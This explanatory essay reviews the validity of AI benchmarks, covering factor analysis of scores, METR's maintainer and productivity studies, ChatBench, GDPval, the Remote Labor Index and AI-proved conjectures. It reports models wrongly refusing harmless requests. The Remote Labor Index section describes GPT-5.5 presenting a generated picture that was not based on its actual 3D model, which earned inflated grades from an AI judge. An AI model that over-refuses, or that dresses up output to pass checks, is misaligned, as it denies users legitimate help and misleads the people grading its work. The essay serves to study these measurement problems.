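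The method can detect clear differences between abilities. Some benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, and others test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on the first kind tended to do badly on the second, and treating the two as separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062.

Many safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, because those with the same label often agreed only weakly. Some correlations between benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were close to zero or negative. The model rated least biased on one benchmark might do poorly on another bias benchmark.

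Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that any of them is badly made, because the thing being measured may have several parts. They compare this to the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs, which need not rise and fall together for the total to be useful. Bias could be similar, since a model might stereotype people in stories but treat job applicants fairly. Each benchmark could then be a sound test of one part, but a company that reported only one could not claim to have measured bias as a whole.

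The scoring format also mattered. The researchers used shared labels and shared formats to predict how strongly pairs of reasoning, reading-comprehension and refusal benchmarks would agree. A shared format predicted agreement better, with a coefficient of 0.275 compared with 0.138 for a shared label. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared label no longer predicted stronger agreement. However, Campbell and Fiske's design requires every benchmark to be built in every format, and nobody had done this. Many refusal benchmarks use written answers graded by a language model, so some of the apparent effect of format may be an effect of subject.

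### A bias test that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a question-answering benchmark labeled as a test of social bias, but its scores may also reflect how well a model reasons. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered from the information given. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may just be reasoning poorly.

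Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score had an average correlation 0.15 higher with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They ran the same check on OR-Bench, which tests for unnecessary refusals, and its original label fitted much better than reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The check therefore doesn't classify every benchmark as a test of general capability.

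A model that answers every BBQ item correctly has not stereotyped anyone in those items, so a high score is still informative. Differences between two models, or improvements from one version to the next, are harder to interpret, because training a model to reason better may raise its BBQ accuracy even if it remains just as biased in other situations. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model. They report BBQ's separate bias score less often.

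### The general factor

Desai and colleagues did not adjust for the fact that some models are better than others at almost everything, which could make capability benchmarks agree. Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people in 1904, when he found that scores on very different mental tests all correlated positively. He proposed a common cause, general intelligence, which he called *g*.

Factor analysis is the standard way to study this pattern. It treats each score as the result of a few unseen factors plus an error specific to that test. With a single factor, the equation is

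score = loading × factor + error

where the loading is how strongly the test reflects the factor. If two tests have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 (with all scores put on a common scale), the correlation between them should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Software looks for loadings that reproduce all the observed correlations, and researchers add more factors if one is not enough. When a single factor accounts for most of the differences between models, it is a general factor.

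*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's test scores. The figure for AI models is often higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, and takes this as a sign that many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

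This share may change as models change. Krakauer found that, on four benchmarks, the main dimension's share of the variation fell from 92% to 64% after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fall is weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised, because the first figure comes from eight models and the second from only four. With four models, the main dimension must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are.

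### Size, release date and ability

A general factor shows that scores move together, but not why. Kearns suspected that much of the reason was model size, meaning the number of parameters, or adjustable values, in a model. The data covered 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Size explained about 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

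Kearns concludes that the general factor largely reflects model size, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" that separates the two. In it, size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores, with room for error at each step. It also uses an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line, because scores flatten out near the bottom and top of a test. Its three main factors account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first involves tasks such as counting objects, the second includes logical deduction and sarcasm, and the third involves tasks that take several steps of reasoning.

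The evidence for this model is mixed. It did better with size included on two standard measures that penalise unnecessary complexity. But when Kearns used the S-shaped curve without size, the three factors had almost the same shares as with it (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Kearns also used the abilities to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

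It's also doubtful that a factor is "illusory", as Kearns puts it, just because it tracks model size. Age predicts children's scores on most school tests well, but older children really can read and calculate better. Similarly, making a model larger may give it a real general ability. Size also explains only part of the correlation between tasks, since the average correlation was still 0.48, down from 0.64, after Kearns removed the effect of size.

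*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used release dates in place of model sizes, which companies no longer publish for most leading models. The data came from a public leaderboard with twelve benchmarks. Four of these, including the paid-work test GDPval, were "economic" benchmarks, meant to represent paid professional work or tasks with many steps. The leaderboard had complete scores for 96 model configurations, some of which were the same model with different settings.

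One factor again dominated, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on that factor. Zhu then adjusted for date and looked for a separate factor behind the four economic benchmarks, using a rule fixed in advance, and found none. By this test, the economic benchmarks did not measure an ability distinct from the one behind the academic tests.

Zhu's second test had a different result. Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, first with a single average and then with three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation, and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037 in Zhu's units, with a 95% interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

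The two results are compatible. With only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be quite strong to stand out from chance, but a weaker pattern can still improve predictions a little. Three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better than the single average did, so the improvement was not specific to economic tasks. It appeared only with linear methods, which fitted the data best. With methods based on decision trees, the single average predicted better.

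### Putting every benchmark on one scale

The research organisation Epoch AI makes practical use of the general factor. If most benchmarks rank models similarly, researchers can combine them into one scale that outlasts any single test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Their formula is close to the one from item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of items:

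expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

The slope measures how sharply scores on a benchmark rise as capability increases. On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. If one was tested only on old, easy benchmarks and the other only on new, hard ones, the comparison relies on models tested on both kinds.

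The scale became the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *Overview* describes as a combination of 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Even then, equal gaps between scores may not be equal gains in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the spacing between scores also comes from the statistical model. The index also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, although the questions would be the same.

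A single overall score also hides what a model is especially good or bad at. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models do better on programming benchmarks than their overall index predicts and worse on mathematics, though the mathematics gap had become small in the most recent versions it covers. Someone choosing a programming assistant would learn more from programming scores than from the overall index.

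### One ability, or several that rise together

The general factor may reflect a real general ability, or it may show that benchmarks with different names measure the same thing. Both can be true, because if one ability drives nearly all the scores, "reasoning" and "knowledge" benchmarks mostly measure that ability.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* contrasts a "deep" world, where a single ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But a model with high scores should also do well on untested tasks in the deep world, while in the contingent world it may do well only if its developers have worked on something similar.

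Two tests can rank models similarly but measure different things. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, and most of that correlation would disappear among children of the same age. The range of models in a study matters for the same reason. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, but warns that including models from many years raises such correlations. Release date is probably not the whole explanation, because Desai and colleagues found similar patterns when they repeated their analysis separately for models released before and after October 2024.

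Claude's uneven profile is some evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on programming, and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics. But a large general ability plus some specialisation could also produce this pattern, and Epoch AI itself considers the evidence weak. A better test would be to train a model on one kind of task and see which other scores improve. Another would be to give models an unusual task absent from their training data, but outsiders rarely know what that data contained.

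For now, the general factor is a good summary of which models score higher overall. The evidence does not support treating a model's reasoning and knowledge scores as separate findings just because the benchmarks have different names.

### Why agreement does not show usefulness

Even perfect agreement among benchmarks would not show that they predict anything else. Suppose test A has a correlation of 0.9 with test B, and test B has a correlation of 0.5 with how well models do a certain job. Test A's correlation with the job could then be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83. The range is wide because the abilities that both tests measure may not be the ones the job requires.

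Benchmark results can also be correlated because the benchmarks have the same flaws. Contamination and training for several popular benchmarks can both raise scores across them, and combining the benchmarks does not correct for this.

Ho and colleagues tested whether their scale could predict data it was not built from. They used models' "time horizons", which measure the length of tasks a model can complete by how long those tasks take people. The scale explained 85% of the variation in time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. This is useful evidence that the scale carries over to new tests, but time horizons also come from a set of test tasks. Similarly, Zhu acknowledges that both tests in *One Capability or Many?* use only leaderboard data.

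Psychologists faced the same limit with *g*. Its correlations with job performance and educational attainment are a large part of the case for taking it seriously. Researchers could establish these correlations only by collecting data on people's work and schooling.

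## How scores compare with results in real work

Researchers have begun to collect the equivalent evidence for AI models by asking professionals to judge the models' work or by timing people who use the models. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a study of this kind on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI had stopped using the month before. In a real project, a code change that passes the benchmark's hidden tests would also have to satisfy a maintainer, one of the programmers who look after the code and decide which changes to accept.

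### Code that passes the tests

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. They reviewed 296 code changes, known as patches, which five AI models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. They also reviewed 47 patches by the human programmers who originally solved the same problems. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already accepted all of them. Review is partly a matter of taste, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68% to avoid penalizing models for that. A model with a raw rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%, meaning that its patches were accepted half as often as the human patches. The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the hidden tests.

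On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject about half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects and ranged from 18 to 43 points.

The exact size of the gap is less certain. With only 47 human patches, the 68% could easily be off by 13 points in either direction, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. That alone could put the average gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which are already in their projects, and this would make the models look worse. On the other hand, METR helped the models by asking maintainers to overlook the lack of new tests, which they would normally expect.

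METR also counted every patch that failed the hidden tests as a rejection, although OpenAI's audit suggests that some of those patches were good. When METR showed maintainers a few of them, covering 27 tasks, it found only one task where a valid patch had failed the tests. Correcting for this barely changed the results.

Acceptance rates also rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. METR calls this weak evidence. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it shrank to 4.1 points, with a very wide margin of error, when METR included only models that were the best available when released.

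The maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the problem and others because they broke something else. They rejected many others only because the code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The balance of these reasons varied by model. Maintainers accepted Claude Opus 4's patches hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of the newer model's patches passed the tests and were rejected only for quality, so its higher test score did reflect real progress.

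METR does not conclude that the models cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since.

### Whether AI saves programmers time

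A patch that needs more work may still save a programmer time. METR's researchers measured this in a randomised trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise those numbers by making code longer. Because the programmers in this trial defined the tasks before the coin flip, the researchers could instead measure how long each one took.

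Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large time savings.

At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The two results are compatible because a programmer who doesn't know which half of a model's answers are right has to check all of them, and one with five years' experience on a project may need little help. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, so the researchers warn against concluding that AI doesn't help other programmers.

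The slowdown does not appear to have lasted. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI now appeared to cut task time by 18% for the ten programmers who had taken part in the first trial and by 4% for the 47 newcomers, though the confidence intervals for both estimates include zero.

METR regards these estimates as unreliable and probably too low, because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a programmer has one task like that and nine others that take two hours either way. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, but if the programmer leaves out the first task, the trial would show no saving.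 METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial is a good reason to distrust self-reports. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their output was with AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The reported gains in value were smaller because people also use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an interactive chart that matters little to the project. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, possibly because they knew how badly programmers had judged their own speed in 2025.

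It is hard to check a benchmark against real work because the one clear experimental result concerns models from early 2025, and later models have made the experiment harder to run.

### The same questions with a person involved

Those trials tested people using AI, whereas a benchmark normally tests a model alone. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared the two kinds of test on the same 396 questions. These covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and came from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b each answered the questions alone. Paid participants answered some of them unaided and others while chatting with one of the models, and earned a small bonus for each correct answer.

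Leaderboards often require a model to reply with a single letter. Accuracy measured that way differed by an average of 21 points from the accuracy of people using the same model. When Chang and colleagues let the model answer in its own words, the difference fell to 10 points. So roughly half of the difference came from an unrealistic test format, which took little effort to change.

The rest had more to do with what people typed. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but that people using it got wrong. The model had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, so people ignoring good advice can't explain most of the errors. In most of the conversations, the person asked something related instead of copying out the question, and often left out a fact that the model needed.

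People also caught some of the models' mistakes, particularly Llama's. On its own, GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama. Among people who went straight to the chatbot, GPT-4o users were only 9 points more accurate than Llama users. Among people who first tried each question themselves, the difference was 5 points. Someone choosing between the models on exam scores alone would have expected a much larger benefit from the better one. Still, using a model generally helped. People corrected 54% of their wrong answers after consulting one, and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

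Doctors had a similar difficulty in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024), a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written descriptions of complex cases and experts scored their reasoning. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have asked poor questions or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

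In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, however, those who had GPT-4 scored higher than those without it on questions about how to manage a patient's care rather than what the diagnosis was. Both trials used written cases, so neither shows what happens to patients.

A model's exam score is evidence of what it knows when someone gives it a complete question. People with a medical worry have to decide which symptoms to mention, and the exam does not test how well a model responds when they leave something out.

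### Two benchmarks built from paid work

Another approach is to make the benchmark more like a job. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks typical of their work. The tasks cover 44 occupations. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quotation for a possible client.

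Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, instead bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly ones they had found through the job site Upwork. Each project includes the client's instructions, the files that came with them and the work that the freelancer delivered. One asks for a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared the two benchmarks:

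| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Source | Tasks that experts devised | Mostly real freelance projects |
| Typical output | Reports, spreadsheets, emails | Designs, videos, 3D models, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| What human graders decide | Whether the AI's work is better than the expert's, worse or equal | Whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's |
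| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both measure the share of tasks on which the AI matched or beat a professional, but their scores give very different impressions of how much paid work AI could do, partly because they test different kinds of work. The Remote Labor Index requires output that graders can view or listen to in a web browser, so it includes a lot of multimedia work, where models were weak. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, where they were strong.

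Brand and Burnham also point to the longer projects in the Remote Labor Index. That seems a weaker explanation given the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026), which found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. The models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. This is also a reason for caution about time horizons, since how long a task takes people may be a fair guide to its difficulty in programming but a poor one elsewhere.

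Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen quickly. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to the required standard when the benchmark came out in October 2025. By July 2026, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. The last two are only about five projects apart, so their order means little.

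Some of the rise came from giving the models more time and better tools. The first models had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. The July models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. The early scores probably understated what the models could do, though perhaps not by much. Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the organisers had extended the time limit and installed more software.

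Neither benchmark covers a whole job. In both, the instructions are complete from the start, nobody changes their mind halfway through, and the worker never has to ask the client a question. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that professionals will hand more tasks to AI and spend more time planning and checking, much as programmers already do. They don't expect high scores to show that AI can replace professionals.

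### Why a score and a result differ

A gap between a score and real results may come from a poor test, from parts of the job that the test leaves out, or from the way people use the system. It's useful to know the cause because better tests won't help people who ask incomplete questions. Researchers can find the cause by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and compared its grades with those of human graders on the same work, so any difference had to come from the grading. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the scores were 18.8% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. It made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to create an attractive picture that wasn't based on it. A grader has to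 open the 3D file to notice this, and the AI judge was bad at using 3D software. The judge ranked the AI models in nearly the same order as people did, so it could still be useful for comparing them.

*ChatBench* similarly isolates the effect of human use, because it kept the questions and models the same and added only a person. The contrast between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index is much harder to interpret, because the two benchmarks differ in their subjects, the source of their tasks, the software available and the exact question put to graders. Nobody has varied these one at a time.

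METR's maintainer study mixes all three causes. If a patch passes the tests without fixing the problem, the tests are poor. If it works but ignores the project's conventions, the tests may check well whether code works, but the benchmark leaves out style. If one comment from a reviewer would have been enough to fix the patch, the problem is that the model had only one attempt. The same patch can fit more than one of these descriptions, so the 24-point gap does not divide neatly between them. A follow-up in which the models could revise their patches would at least show how much of the gap disappears.

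### High scores and new mathematics

The strongest evidence that benchmark scores do reflect real-world capability comes from mathematics. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that models had reached 94% on the FrontierMath benchmark by September. That month, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the limits of efficient computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

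Models were getting much better at mathematics, as their rising benchmark scores suggested, and people who dismissed those scores as memorisation missed an important change. Contamination can produce a high score, and OpenAI's access to FrontierMath problems gave people a reason to suspect it, but it cannot explain the proof of a conjecture that nobody had proved before.

FrontierMath's predictive validity is uncertain, because a programming benchmark, or simply the date, might have predicted the proofs equally well. Models improved at almost everything during this period, and those that did well on one benchmark strongly tended to do well on others. A proper test would give several models from the same few months the same open problems, computing power and human help, then check whether those with higher FrontierMath scores solved more. Outsiders can't run this test while companies obtain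 some of their best results with unreleased models. The test would also have worked better before the benchmark neared saturation.

A benchmark score can still help predict performance in real work when the two are related only through a shared cause. Barometers help people forecast storms without causing them, because falling air pressure affects both the needle and the weather. The forecast fails if someone moves the needle by hand. Similarly, developers can train a model heavily on problems like those in a benchmark, which may raise its score much more than its ability to do research.

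Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case. A conjecture has a precise statement and a computer can check the proof, so this research resembles a benchmark item more than most paid work does. The proofs are good evidence of how AI would do on other problems with those two features, but much weaker evidence of how it would do at designing a bathroom, where the client may not know what they want until they see it.
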